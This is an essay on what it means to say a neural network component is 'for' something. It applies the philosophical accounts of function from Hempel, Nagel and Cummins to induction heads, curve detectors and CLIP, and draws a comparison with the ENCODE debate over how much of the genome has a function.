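# What a learned circuit is for: functional explanation, intervention and training objectives in neural networks

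## What is being asked when we ask what a network component is for

A function claim about a neural network is a claim that some part of the network is for something, for example that a neuron is for detecting curves or that a small group of connections is for copying an earlier word. Such claims are common in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks produce their outputs. Biologists make claims of the same form about hearts and kidneys, and philosophers have long disagreed about what those claims mean. The disagreement carries over to networks, where nobody put the parts in place by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

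### Networks and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that stay fixed once training is over. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares them to the compiled instructions of a computer program, because the network's behaviour follows from them but it takes reverse engineering to see how. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation and change with every input. A component is any part that a researcher singles out for study, such as a neuron, a connection or a direction in the space of activations.

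A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad a prediction was, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 3.0 if the model gave that token a probability of 5 per cent, and about 0.7 if it gave 50 per cent. Training is meant to reduce the average loss over the training text, which is called the training objective.

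Gradient descent is the procedure that brings it down. For each weight *w*, a computer works out how much the loss *L* would rise or fall if that weight alone changed slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers *L*:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats on more text. The rule does not refer to any part of the network larger than a single weight.

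Most language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to move information from one position in the text to another. At each token, a head computes a share for that token and each earlier one, then brings forward information mainly from the tokens with large shares. Researchers say that the head "attends to" those tokens. Heads are arranged in layers, so a head in a later layer can use the output of heads in earlier layers. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, use a stricter definition, which requires the set to closely replicate the full model's performance on a narrow task.

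### The induction head

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a kind of attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B.

In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word treated as one token, the model has to predict what follows the second "cat". The circuit consists of two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" now contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", the later head, called the induction head, attends strongly to any position whose copied information matches the current token. Here that is the position of "sat". The induction head then copies information about "sat" to the current position and raises the logit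 for "sat", the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must show prefix matching, which means that it attends to tokens that previously followed the current one, and copying, which means that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict them only from the repetition, not from grammar or memorised word pairs. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that a complete account of how a model continues "ABABA" would have to go beyond the induction head and explain how the model identifies a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier occurrences to predicting "B".

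### Four questions about one head

*What makes the head active?* An attention head always distributes its attention over some positions, so "active" here means that a large share goes to a matching position. This can happen when the current token has occurred before, as it has at the second "cat" but not the first.

The component's output directly raises the logit of "sat". Because probabilities must sum to one, this also lowers the probabilities of "purred", "ran" and every other candidate. The output also passes into any later layers, where it changes the activations of other components, which in turn affect the prediction.

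Asking what a component is for can mean asking how it serves some capacity of the network, and the answer depends on which capacity one picks. One such capacity is repeating a passage word for word. Olsson and colleagues studied a broader one, in-context learning, by which they mean that a model predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones. They measured it as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th, and hypothesized that induction heads account for most of it in transformers of any size. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but acknowledged that their evidence for large models was correlational. Whether or not the hypothesis is true, "it is for copying" and "it is for in-context learning" can both describe one head with one output, because they name different capacities.

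*Why did training produce the head and keep it?* This is a question about history. One answer is that gradient descent built up the head because changes to the weights that improved its copying also lowered the loss, since names and phrases recur in ordinary text. The head might instead be a by-product of changes that lowered the loss in some other way. It might also have formed for one reason and survived for another. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training, just when in-context learning sharply improves, but the timing is consistent with several of these histories.

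"This head is for copying" is ambiguous between a claim about capacity and a claim about history. It can mean that copying is what the head now contributes to something the network can do, which is called a causal-role function. It can also mean that copying is the past effect that explains why the head is there, which is called a selected-effect function or proper function.

A component's contribution to a network's capacities and the history that explains its presence can vary independently. Suppose two networks have exactly the same weights, but one was trained by gradient descent and the other was written by hand, as researchers sometimes do to test their tools on a case where they already know the answer. The copying head does the same thing on every input in both networks, so it makes the same contribution to every capacity. But in the handwritten network the head is there because an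 engineer wanted a copier, while in the trained network nobody wanted one. The contribution can also change while the history stays the same. If people use the trained network only on lists of product codes in which no token recurs, the head no longer contributes any copying to that task. In *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975) writes that a bowl-like hollow in a huge stone may have the function of holding holy water, but if a glacier left the hollow there, its function does not explain its presence.

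The distinction matters because the two readings support different predictions. If the head contributes copying now, then ablating it, by replacing its output with zero or some neutral value, should damage copying unless other components compensate. If training kept the head because copying lowered the loss, then a network trained on text without repetition should tend not to develop such a head. An experimenter can test the first prediction on a finished network in an afternoon, but testing the second requires a new training run, even if ablation damages copying as predicted.

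### Why an effect is not yet a function

Only some effects count as functions on either reading. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel illustrated this with the heart in a 1959 essay that Cummins discusses. A heartbeat circulates the blood and also makes sounds. Both effects are regular, and a doctor may find the sounds very useful. Still, physiologists say that the heartbeat has the function of circulating blood but not of making sounds, so "function" cannot just mean "effect". Hempel's criterion was that circulation, unlike heart sounds, secures conditions the organism needs in order to work properly.

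A heart makes sounds as well as circulating blood, and an induction head likewise has effects besides copying. Its multiplications warm the chip. It lowers the probability of "purred" whenever it raises that of "sat", so if the text runs "The cat sat on the mat. The cat purred", it makes the prediction worse. Someone measuring the head's effects would find these as reliably as copying. Calling copying the function and the rest side effects therefore requires a further standard, and it is not obvious where that standard comes from for networks. For the heart, Hempel could appeal to the proper working of the organism. The proper working of a language model might be low loss on its training text, answers that its users want, or success at whichever task the researcher is studying, and a component can help with one of these and hurt another.

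The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists some tests that philosophers commonly set for an account of biological function, while noting that not everyone accepts them. On a good account, functions should help explain something. The account should also distinguish a part's function from its accidental uses, since noses hold up glasses but are not for that. And it should allow for malfunction, so that a part can have a function and fail to perform it. Each test also applies to network components. An archivist could use the attention pattern of an induction head to find duplicated passages in old documents, but few people would conclude that the head is for archiving. It is hard to say whether the head malfunctions when it predicts that a pattern will repeat and the text continues differently. Perhaps it performs its function correctly, but on a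 text where doing so doesn't help prediction.

### What interpretability researchers mean by "functional role"

In their review of the field's open problems, Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it into parts, describing each part's functional role, and validating the descriptions. For them, a description of a component's functional role explains what causes it to activate, what happens after it activates, or preferably both. The definition of an induction head fits this well, since prefix matching is the condition under which the head responds and copying is what it then does.

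Both halves of that usage concern the finished network and correspond to the questions about activation and output. They leave open which capacity the component serves and why training produced it. In practice, researchers go further. When Olsson and colleagues set out to show that induction heads "serve a more expansive function" connected with in-context learning, they are making a claim about a contribution to a capacity. Showing that the heads perform prefix matching and copying is no longer enough to settle whether that claim is true.

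Even the more modest descriptions are easy to get wrong. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have often treated hypotheses about components as conclusions. A common method is to collect the inputs on which a component is most active and look for what they share. Their review cites work from 2021 in which researchers applied this method to directions in the activation space of BERT, an earlier language model, and found dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the examples. Single neurons and attention heads can also respond to several unrelated things, so a head may not have a single role. Sharkey and colleagues propose testing whether a description predicts the network's behaviour, including what happens after someone alters the component. This is a sensible test of a claim about how the component works now, but a description could pass it without explaining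 how the component arose.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation may be guiding the field's experiments. They recommend the philosophical literature on mechanistic explanation, in which one first picks out a phenomenon and then identifies the parts and activities whose organisation produces it. They also doubt that a network has a single true division into parts. A division that helps with controlling outputs may be poor for detecting deception. If they are right, a claim about what a head is for is incomplete unless it specifies the phenomenon the head helps to produce. They define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system. On this definition, any statement that a network "represents" something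 contains a claim about function, with the same ambiguity.

Williams and colleagues describe a case in which conceptual work of this sort changed experiments. Some researchers had decoded from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and concluded that they had found the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state that carries information is not a belief unless the system uses it. In response, later experimenters assembled new datasets and intervened on the activations to see whether the outputs changed accordingly. Function raises a closely parallel problem, because a component can have a property that plays no role in what the system does.

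### The positions

Philosophers disagree about what a function claim explains. Hempel and Ernest Nagel thought it helps explain why a part is present by referring to something the whole system does or needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel required the part to be sufficient for the effect, while Nagel required it to be necessary. Cummins replied that a function claim explains a capacity of the system, and that a part's function is what it contributes to that capacity. Larry Wright, like Hempel and Nagel, sought to explain why the part is present. He held that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Selected-effects accounts interpret Wright's "because" as referring to a history of selection. For a trained network, one can also appeal to the training objective alone and say that a component is there because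 training lowered the loss, without claiming anything about what that component did to lower it.

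## Hempel and Nagel on explaining a part by its function

Hempel asked whether the function of the heartbeat can explain why vertebrates have one. Most of the problems he found with functions come from holding them to a strict standard of scientific explanation.

### The deductive model

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, Hempel (1905–1997) was the principal proponent of the covering-law theory of explanation. On this theory, to explain a fact is to derive it from a law of nature and particular circumstances. Hempel gives the example of a copper rod in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965). Copper rods lengthen when heated, this rod is copper and someone heated it, so it lengthened. The premises must be true, and the conclusion must follow from them. Hempel also accepted explanations based on statistical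 laws, where the premises only make the conclusion highly probable.

Hempel and Oppenheim had set out the deductive version in *The Logic of Explanation* (1948). They also thought that explanation and prediction have the same form, as Wesley Salmon notes in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989). Anyone who had known beforehand about the copper and the heat could have predicted that the rod would lengthen. If functions explain in this way, someone who knows what an organism needs should be able to work out which parts it has.

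### Hempel's schema

Hempel looked for a pattern of explanation common to physiology and anthropology. Anthropologists of the time, such as Bronisław Malinowski, explained rituals by their social functions. A rain dance may never bring rain, but it gathers people in hard times, and that effect was supposed to explain why the practice survives. Both the dance and the heartbeat are examples of a fairly persistent trait *i* in a system *s*. Under certain internal and external conditions, the trait has effects that satisfy a condition *n* that the system needs to stay in working order.

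To turn this pattern into an explanation of why the trait is there, one would have to argue as follows. Cummins quotes the steps from Hempel's 1959 essay, and they are paraphrased here:

- (a) At time *t*, system *s* works adequately in a setting of kind *c*.
- (b) *s* works adequately in such a setting only if condition *n* holds.
- (c) If trait *i* were present in *s*, its effects would make *n* hold.
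- (d) Therefore trait *i* is present in *s* at *t*.

For the heartbeat, *s* is a vertebrate, and *n* is the supply of nutrients and removal of waste that circulation makes possible. The premises are that the animal is in good health, that it could not be healthy without that supply and removal, and that a heartbeat would provide them. The conclusion is that the animal has a heartbeat.

The conclusion is true but does not follow. Premises (a) and (b) together establish that *n* holds. Premise (c) leads from the trait to *n*, whereas the argument needs a step from *n* to the trait. If A stands for "the system works adequately", N for "the need is satisfied" and I for "the trait is present", the argument has this form:

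A; A → N; I → N; therefore I.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. An everyday example is concluding that it has rained because rain wets the street and the street is wet, when a cleaning truck may have just gone by. Hempel saw that treating the argument as a statistical explanation would not make it work either, because the premises do not make the trait highly probable.

A functional equivalent is a different item that would satisfy the same need equally well. Salmon's example is the jackrabbit, which cools itself by sending blood through its very large ears. Dogs cool themselves by panting and people by sweating, so nobody could deduce that an animal has large ears from the fact that it lives in a hot place and must lose heat somehow.

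The obvious repair is to replace (c) with a stronger premise:

- (c′) Condition *n* would hold in *s* only if trait *i* were present.

In symbols this is N → I, and the conclusion now follows. But Hempel rejected the repair because premises of this kind are usually false. Surgeons keep blood circulating with artificial pumps, so a heart is not necessary for circulation. This leaves a dilemma, because the argument is invalid with (c), even if all its premises are true, and normally has a false premise with (c′).

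### What Hempel thought could be saved

Hempel avoided the fallacy by drawing a weaker conclusion. If *n* holds, then at least one of the items that would satisfy *n* in this system and setting is present. This tells us only that the animal has a heart or something that does the same job.

In the title essay of the 1965 volume, Hempel discussed a similar shortfall in one of Freud's explanations. Freud had written "Thursday, October 20th" under a September date, and he attributed the slip to a wish that a patient due in October would come sooner. Hempel pointed out that even if we grant Freud a general law about wishes and slips, it implies only that the slip would express the wish in some way, not that he would write that particular date. Hempel called this a partial explanation, and added that such explanations are weaker the more the class of outcomes they account for exceeds the class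 to be explained. We can judge the weaker conclusion about functional equivalents in the same way. It is informative if only two or three items could satisfy the need, but much less so if hundreds could.

The definition of the class also matters. If its members have nothing in common except that they satisfy the need, the conclusion is only that something satisfies the need. Cummins objects that at best "one can deduce circulators from circulation". To conclude anything about the heart, one has to add that the heart is a circulator, and Cummins thinks this claim needs analysis as much as the original claim about the heart's function did.

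Premise (a) causes a separate difficulty. A doctor can check that an animal is healthy today, but predicting which traits it will have next month requires a reason to think it will still be healthy then. Hempel held that functional analysis has empirical content only if it includes a stated hypothesis of self-regulation. To state one, a researcher specifies a range of states and a range of circumstances, and predicts that if something pushes the system out of those states while the circumstances stay within their range, the system will return. For example, a heat pump with a thermostat brings a house back to roughly the same temperature in a wide range of weather, and an engineer can say in advance how cold it would have to be outside for the pump to fail. Without such limits, the claim that a system develops whatever it needs is compatible with any outcome, because any breakdown can be attributed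 to too great a disturbance.

According to Salmon, Hempel concluded that functional analysis is not an admissible kind of explanation and has only heuristic value, as an aid to discovery. As Peter McLaughlin points out in *What Functions Explain* (2000), nobody objects to this heuristic use, in which a biologist can start from energy conversion and ask whether some structure in the cell carries it out. Salmon accepted Hempel's logic but argued that, since functional explanations have a legitimate place in science, explanations cannot always be arguments of the kind Hempel required.

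### Nagel's necessary conditions

In 1961, Ernest Nagel defended the version that Hempel had rejected. He held that the statement "the function of A is to enable a system to engage in process P" is a compressed argument. Its premises are that every system with this organisation, in this environment, engages in P, and that such a system would not do so if it lacked A. The conclusion is that such a system must have A. Nagel's main example was chlorophyll. Green plants photosynthesise and would not do so without chlorophyll, so they must contain it.

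The argument is valid, and Nagel answered the worry about functional equivalents by saying that, as far as anyone knows, green plants have no substitute for chlorophyll. Cummins replies that this answer doesn't work for hearts, which do have substitutes. He then offers Nagel a better defence, which is to restrict the claim to vertebrates at the present stage of evolution that have not had surgery, since those animals cannot circulate blood without a heart. The claim about the jackrabbit can be defended in the same way. Panting and sweating use up water, which a desert animal can't spare, so large ears were perhaps its only available means of cooling itself.

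Cummins's counterexample to the improved defence is his own left kidney, whose function is to eliminate waste from his blood. Under normal circumstances, his right kidney would clear the waste without it. The left kidney becomes necessary only if something goes badly wrong with the right one, and not even then if he is connected to a kidney machine. So the claim about its function is true even though the corresponding claim of necessity is false.

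A defender of Nagel might answer that only the pair of kidneys has the function. Cummins supposes that scientists had at first known only about the left kidney. If the defender were right, anything they said about its function would have been false, which is hard to believe. Cummins adds that the brain's hemispheres duplicate some of each other's mechanisms. In principle, one particular duplicate would be necessary under certain conditions, but neuroscientists usually can't specify them. They still make well-confirmed claims about what the mechanism does, so those claims can't depend on knowing the conditions.

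According to Salmon, Nagel seemed in 1956 to think that functional analysis would follow the same pattern in sociology as in physiology, but by 1961 he doubted that functional equivalents could be dismissed as easily in sociology. It is difficult to show, for example, that no other ceremony could have held a community together.

Nagel also tried to define which systems have goals that their parts can serve. According to *Functional explanation* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted a system as goal-directed roughly if several of its parts together keep some feature steady as conditions change, and those parts affect one another but have logically independent states. The regulation of body temperature is an example. Nagel admitted that this definition does not clearly exclude elastic solids, such as a rubber block, which return to their old shape after a disturbance but which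 nobody thinks have goals.

### Does the effect help to cause the part?

Cummins has a deeper objection, which would stand even if there were no functional equivalents. One can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the building is that tall. Likewise, he argues, a valid deduction of chlorophyll from photosynthesis would not explain why chlorophyll is there. To explain the presence of a naturally occurring structure, one has to cite what caused it to appear, and in his view what the structure does is causally irrelevant to its appearance.

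He grants that biologists are right to infer the presence of chlorophyll from photosynthesis, because chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of photosynthesis. But here chlorophyll explains photosynthesis, and Hempel and Nagel wanted the reverse.

Artefacts seem to be an exception. "Because its shadow tells the time" is a good answer to the question of why a sundial has an upright rod. Cummins thinks this answer works only because it gives the maker's reason for putting the rod there. Even then, the cause is the maker's belief about what the rod will do, and the maker would have held that belief even if the rod had failed. If the rod were a fragment of a ruined building that had fallen there by chance, its shadow would not explain its presence, just as holding holy water does not explain the glacier's hollow.

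Functional explanation also seems to explain a part's presence by something that happens later. Justin Garson notes that a kidney must be part of the organism before it can filter blood, so it is puzzling how its filtering could explain its presence, unless the future can influence the past. One possible reply is that explaining why something is present doesn't require giving its causes. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* attributes this position to some advocates of functional analysis in history and anthropology, but does not adopt it.

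Selection theorists agree that the explanation must be causal but deny that the effect is irrelevant. They argue that the filtering done by earlier kidneys helped to make kidneys common, and so helps to explain why an animal alive now has them. Cummins holds that an organism has its traits because of the genetic plan it inherited. The two sides disagree about whether explaining why a trait is common in a population also explains why one individual has it. His objection therefore rules out explaining a kidney's presence by what that same kidney will do, but it doesn't settle whether the past effects of other kidneys could help to explain it.

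### The schema applied to an induction head

Hempel and Nagel did not design their accounts for anything like a language model. McLaughlin observes that neither was much interested in the functions of artefacts, and that Hempel's analysis does not fit most of them. A car radio has a function, for instance, but the car runs well without it. A trained network is an odd case, because engineers made the whole but did not place the parts. Someone who applies the schema to it also has to decide what "works adequately" means. If it means a loss below some stated figure, the argument for an induction head goes like this:

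- (a) At the end of training, model *s* has a loss below the stated figure on ordinary text, in which names and phrases recur.
- (b) *s* has so low a loss on such text only if it uses what followed a token earlier to predict what follows it now.
- (c) If *s* contained an induction head, it would use earlier text in this way.
- (d) Therefore *s* contains an induction head.

Premise (a) is a measurement, but premise (b) is harder to establish because it rules out every other way of reaching the same loss. An experimenter could replace the earlier occurrences of repeated phrases with unrelated words and measure how much worse the model predicts the later ones. A large rise in loss would show that this model relies on the repetition, but not that a model unable to use repetition could never reach the same loss, perhaps by having learned more about which words commonly go together.

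Premise (c) is the easiest to test. Part of it is true by definition, since a head that did not copy would not count as an induction head. But the head may not raise the logit enough to affect the model's output, because another component in the network might lower the same logit. To test this, one could ablate the other components that copy, leave the head in place, and see whether the model still continues repeated sequences.

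Researchers more often ablate the head itself, which tests the stronger premise (c′), that the model would copy only if the head were present. If the model still copies, (c′) is false of that model, but the head may still be for copying, just as the left kidney is for clearing waste. How often networks contain such spare parts is an empirical question. If copying collapses, the head is necessary in that model with all the other weights fixed. This is the improved version of Nagel's claim, with "has not undergone surgery" replaced by "has exactly these other weights". The restriction makes the claim true by excluding every alternative that training might have produced, so the collapse does not show that training had to produce this head.

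The model could copy in other ways. It could use a second induction head in another layer, or a different arrangement in which one head finds the earlier "cat" and a later head attends to the position just after it. The argument therefore supports only Hempel's weaker conclusion that, if (a) and (b) are true, the model contains an induction head or something else that uses repetition.

### Removing the head and resuming training

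A network with fixed weights is a poor candidate for self-regulation in Hempel's sense. If someone removes an attention head, any loss in performance that the other components don't make up immediately is permanent. During training, the remaining weights can still change to compensate. An experimenter could therefore test for self-regulation by holding the head's output at zero, so that it can't recover, and letting training continue.

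A self-regulation hypothesis for this case would need definite limits. It might state that if the experimenter removes no more than two induction heads and keeps the training text and step size unchanged, the model's loss on repeated random sequences will return to within 5 per cent of its earlier value within ten thousand steps. These numbers are illustrative, but someone has to choose them before the experiment, since otherwise any failure to recover could be blamed on not waiting long enough. The hypothesis predicts that copying will return, but not which component will do it. With the original head held at zero, that component would have to be a functional equivalent.

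If copying returned through other heads, that would support the hypothesis and count against any claim that the original head was indispensable. If the loss on ordinary text recovered but copying did not, that would count against premise (b), because the model would have reached the required loss without using repetition. If neither recovered within the stated limits, the hypothesis would be false for disturbances of that size, even if a longer run or larger steps might have succeeded.

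A useful comparison would be to resume training on text with all repetition removed. Copying no longer lowers the loss on such text, so it should not return if the need for it causes the recovery. This would also help distinguish the network from Nagel's rubber block, which springs back to the same shape whether or not anyone needs it to. The hypothesis about the network implies that recovery depends on whether copying lowers the loss.

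Such a recovery would not require the future to act on the past, because without the head the model predicts repeated phrases badly, and the higher loss changes the direction in which gradient descent moves the remaining weights. This fits Nagel's view that a causal explanation can in principle replace any teleological one. But these causes begin with a deficit in copying, which many different components could make up. They would explain why the model came to contain a component that copies, but not why that component was an induction head. That would depend on the weights the model had at the time and on which changes to them lowered the loss.

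## Function as present contribution to a system

Hempel and Nagel wanted the function of the heart to explain why vertebrates have hearts, whereas Cummins thought it explains how vertebrates circulate their blood. The deduction that failed in Hempel's schema then works in the opposite direction: vertebrates with a normally beating heart circulate blood, this animal has such a heart, so it circulates blood. Functional equivalents and spare kidneys are no longer a problem, because Cummins does not infer the part from its effect.

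### Cummins's definition

According to Cummins, saying that a part has a function partly means saying that it has a disposition, which is to say that it would behave in a certain way under certain conditions. He describes two ways of explaining dispositions, one of which is to apply a general law. For example, some objects rise when released under water. Archimedes' principle explains this by comparing an object's weight with the weight of the water it displaces, and the explanation does not have to mention the object's parts.

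The other way to explain a disposition is to break it down into simpler ones. Dispositions explained this way are usually called capacities. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the line combines the tasks in the right order. A worker can do many other things, but their function on the line is the task that helps explain what the line can do.

Cummins builds his definition on this kind of analysis. The function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to φ, relative to an analysis *A* of the system's capacity to ψ, if and only if:

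- *x* can φ in *s*, and
- *A* explains appropriately and adequately how *s* can ψ, partly by citing *x*'s capacity to φ.

For the induction head, *s* is the language model and ψ is continuing a repeated passage. *A* is the two-head account of how the model does this, and φ is the later head's matching and copying. "The head is for copying" is shorthand for all of this. People omit the analysis when it is clear which one they mean, as in "the heart functions as a pump".

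The definition ties a part's function to a capacity of the system that contains it. A whole organism therefore has a function only if it belongs to a larger system, such as a hive. Likewise, a whole language model has no function on its own, though it might have the function of drafting replies within a company's customer service.

### When an analysis is worth giving

Cummins saw that his definition might count making a throbbing sound as a function of the heart. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own noise, the noises combine into a general circulatory noise, and the heart gives it its throb and changing tempo. This is presumably true and looks like an analysis of what the system can do. If the analysis is a good one, the heart has that function under his definition.

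He replied that an analysis is more or less interesting depending on three things:

- how much less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity they explain,
- how much they differ from it in kind, and
- how complex the organisation is that combines them.

The more a system's capacities differ from those of its parts, the more the explanation depends on how the parts are organised. Organisation explains little about the circulatory noise, because the parts make noise and so does the whole. But when a machine whose components only store ones and zeros can solve logic problems, nearly all of the explanation lies in how the components work together. Cummins admitted that there is no sharp line between such cases, but talk of functions makes less sense the less organisation matters.

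The induction circuit meets these standards well. Neither head can continue a repeated passage by itself. One moves information forward by a single position, and the other compares and copies. Their order also matters, because the later head needs the information moved by the earlier one to find a match. By contrast, if a model raises the probability of "York" after "New" through weights leading directly from the current token to the output, saying that these weights are for raising "York" after "New" only restates the capacity.

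### Networks as mechanisms

Causal-role functions suit interpretability because a researcher can look for them in the finished network without knowing how any component arose. Cummins thought biologists could also identify functions without knowing a trait's history. If flying stopped helping pigeons survive, perhaps because they had plenty of food and no predators, biologists would still say that a pigeon's wings enable it to fly. Similarly, a researcher can explain how a model does something that has never been useful to anyone.

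Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that once AI systems are complex enough, researchers should study them as biologists study organisms. They recommend breaking a capacity down into sub-functions, finding the part of the system that carries out each one, and then rebuilding the system from what they have learned. Rabiza (2026) recommends the same steps for explainable AI (XAI) in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. Both works draw on the new mechanists, philosophers who write about mechanistic explanation. Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, says that many of these philosophers seem to take Cummins's view of function for granted.

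Their shared example is a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues traced it through five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Neurons near the input respond to small striped patterns, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones respond to full curves. The researchers worried that these last neurons might be detecting particular curved objects, so they tested them on artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference. One of the researchers then set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the same scheme, and the network responded to the test images much as InceptionV1 did.

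The handmade network tests whether the analysis is adequate in Cummins's sense. If the listed capacities produce curve detection when combined as described, the analysis leaves out nothing essential. The test can't show that InceptionV1 uses this scheme. The researchers' evidence for that was the connections they had traced in its weights. The analysis does moderately well by Cummins's other standards. Lines are simpler than curves, but a line detector and a curve detector are much the same kind of thing. The components become very different in kind from a curve detector only when the analysis reaches the multiplications and additions inside each neuron.

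Some mechanists would object that a network is an abstract calculation, while a complete mechanistic explanation has to specify the physical parts. Rabiza answers that an explanation of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out the hardware. Cummins would not have seen a difficulty, since one of his examples is the circuit diagram, in which a symbol stands for any physical object with the right capacity.

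Kästner and Crook are more hopeful about networks than about brains, because researchers know every weight and can intervene precisely on any of them. An experimenter can check whether a head can copy and whether its copying contributes to the output, although producing a change is easier than interpreting it.

### Are causal-role functions too cheap?

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, object that if every causal role is a function, producing heat is as much a function of neurons as producing electrical signals. Cummins's standards deal with this example fairly well. The heat of a brain is more or less the sum of the heat of its cells, so analysing it is about as trivial as analysing the circulatory noise.

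Garson gives harder cases, such as myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts receptors in the muscles and the patient becomes paralysed. On Cummins's account, researchers analysing how this happens could rightly say that causing paralysis is a function of the receptors. Garson grants that Cummins's standards explain why a dropped vase does not have the function of falling. But he thinks they can't explain why an embryo's neural tube does not have the function of producing anencephaly, a fatal condition in which much of the brain never forms. The development of a disease can be as intricately organised as that of a healthy organ.

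The same thing happens in networks. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, a model that learned to match images from the internet with their accompanying text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers traced this to neurons that respond to both images and written text. An analysis of CLIP's capacity to mistake apples for phones would cite these neurons, and by Cummins's standards it would be about as good as an analysis of how CLIP recognises phones.

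Cummins could accept this, since the claim is relative to an analysis. It means only that the neurons' response to written words helps to explain the mistake, which is true and worth knowing. But he can't explain why people want to count recognising a phone as a function and being misled by a label as a fault. Garson thinks that medicine needs this distinction, because seeing a disease as the result of a broken mechanism connects its causes with what that mechanism normally does. In CLIP, however, nothing is broken, because the neurons respond to the label as they would to the same word in any other picture, and the training task may well have rewarded reading. Calling the result a fault requires a standard for what CLIP ought to do, and the training task doesn't obviously supply the right one.

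### How much of the genome has a function?

Geneticists had a large public dispute over whether functions were being assigned too easily, and both sides gave figures. The ENCODE project set out to map activity along human DNA, such as where cells copy it into RNA, how they package it and where proteins bind to it. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) reported "biochemical functions for 80% of the genome" (more exactly, 80.4 per cent). Many journalists took this as a refutation of the old view that most human DNA is "junk".

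Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, raise two objections. First, the fact that genes known to matter have these activities doesn't show that all DNA with these activities matters, because cells are noisy and some copying and binding will happen by accident. Second, the project used "function" for causal roles, while people who call DNA junk mean that natural selection has not favoured it for any benefit to the organism. Certain repeated sequences have a causal role in Huntington's disease, for example, but that role is not why they are there. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015), in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, mock the project by saying that, by its reasoning, a pedestrian hit by a car would have the function of denting the hood.

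Critics preferred to estimate how much of the genome selection has preserved. They compare the genomes of related species and look for stretches that have changed less than they would have through mutation alone. Early comparisons with the mouse suggested about 5 per cent. As Doolittle and Brunet recount, a later analysis lowered the figure to between 2.56 and 3.25 per cent, and *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) then raised it to 8.2 per cent. The highest estimate of this kind was 20 per cent. Graur also argued from population genetics that the functional share could not exceed 25 per cent. More recently, *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* estimated that mutations do harm at 9.0 to 9.2 per cent of noncoding bases.

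These estimates have weaknesses too. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, argue that they are circular, because they assume that DNA left by transposons, which are sequences that copy themselves around the genome, has no function. Doolittle and Brunet accept that the method gives only a lower limit, since different sequences can do the same job. But they doubt that the true figure could be as high as 80 per cent, because some lungfish have genomes about 36 times the size of ours, and it is hard to see why they would need so much more DNA than we do.

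The 80 per cent figure measures biochemical activity and the 8 per cent figure measures preservation by selection, so they don't contradict each other. *Ten things you should know about transposable elements* notes that, strictly speaking, ENCODE claimed only biochemical activity, and that critics also blamed the consortium for failing to prevent the misleading headlines. The 2012 standard was also looser than Cummins's. His definition requires naming a capacity of the cell and explaining how a given stretch of DNA contributes to it, and showing that a protein binds there is not enough. A later ENCODE paper, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, comes closer, since it counts biochemical activities only if they have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation".

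If a similar survey of a network counted a neuron as functional whenever removing it changed any output, it would probably count nearly all of them. Doolittle and Brunet ask three questions about a stretch of DNA that also apply to a network component. Does it have any effect beyond being there? Does that effect now benefit the organism or, for a network, lower the loss? Did a past benefit of that kind cause it to be there? ENCODE answered only the first question. In an earlier paper, *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) propose keeping "function" for cases with the right history and using "role" or "activity" for the rest. Interpretability researchers could easily adopt this usage and say that a head has a role in copying.

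### Who chooses the capacity?

Doolittle and colleagues also warn that causal roles can come to depend entirely on the investigator, because the investigator decides which system and which capacity to study. That choice can affect what the investigator concludes about the system's parts. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* gives the example of Galen, who thought that the heart moved clean blood past waste-carrying blood and therefore took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey thought of the heart as a pump, which led him to identify correctly what its muscles do.

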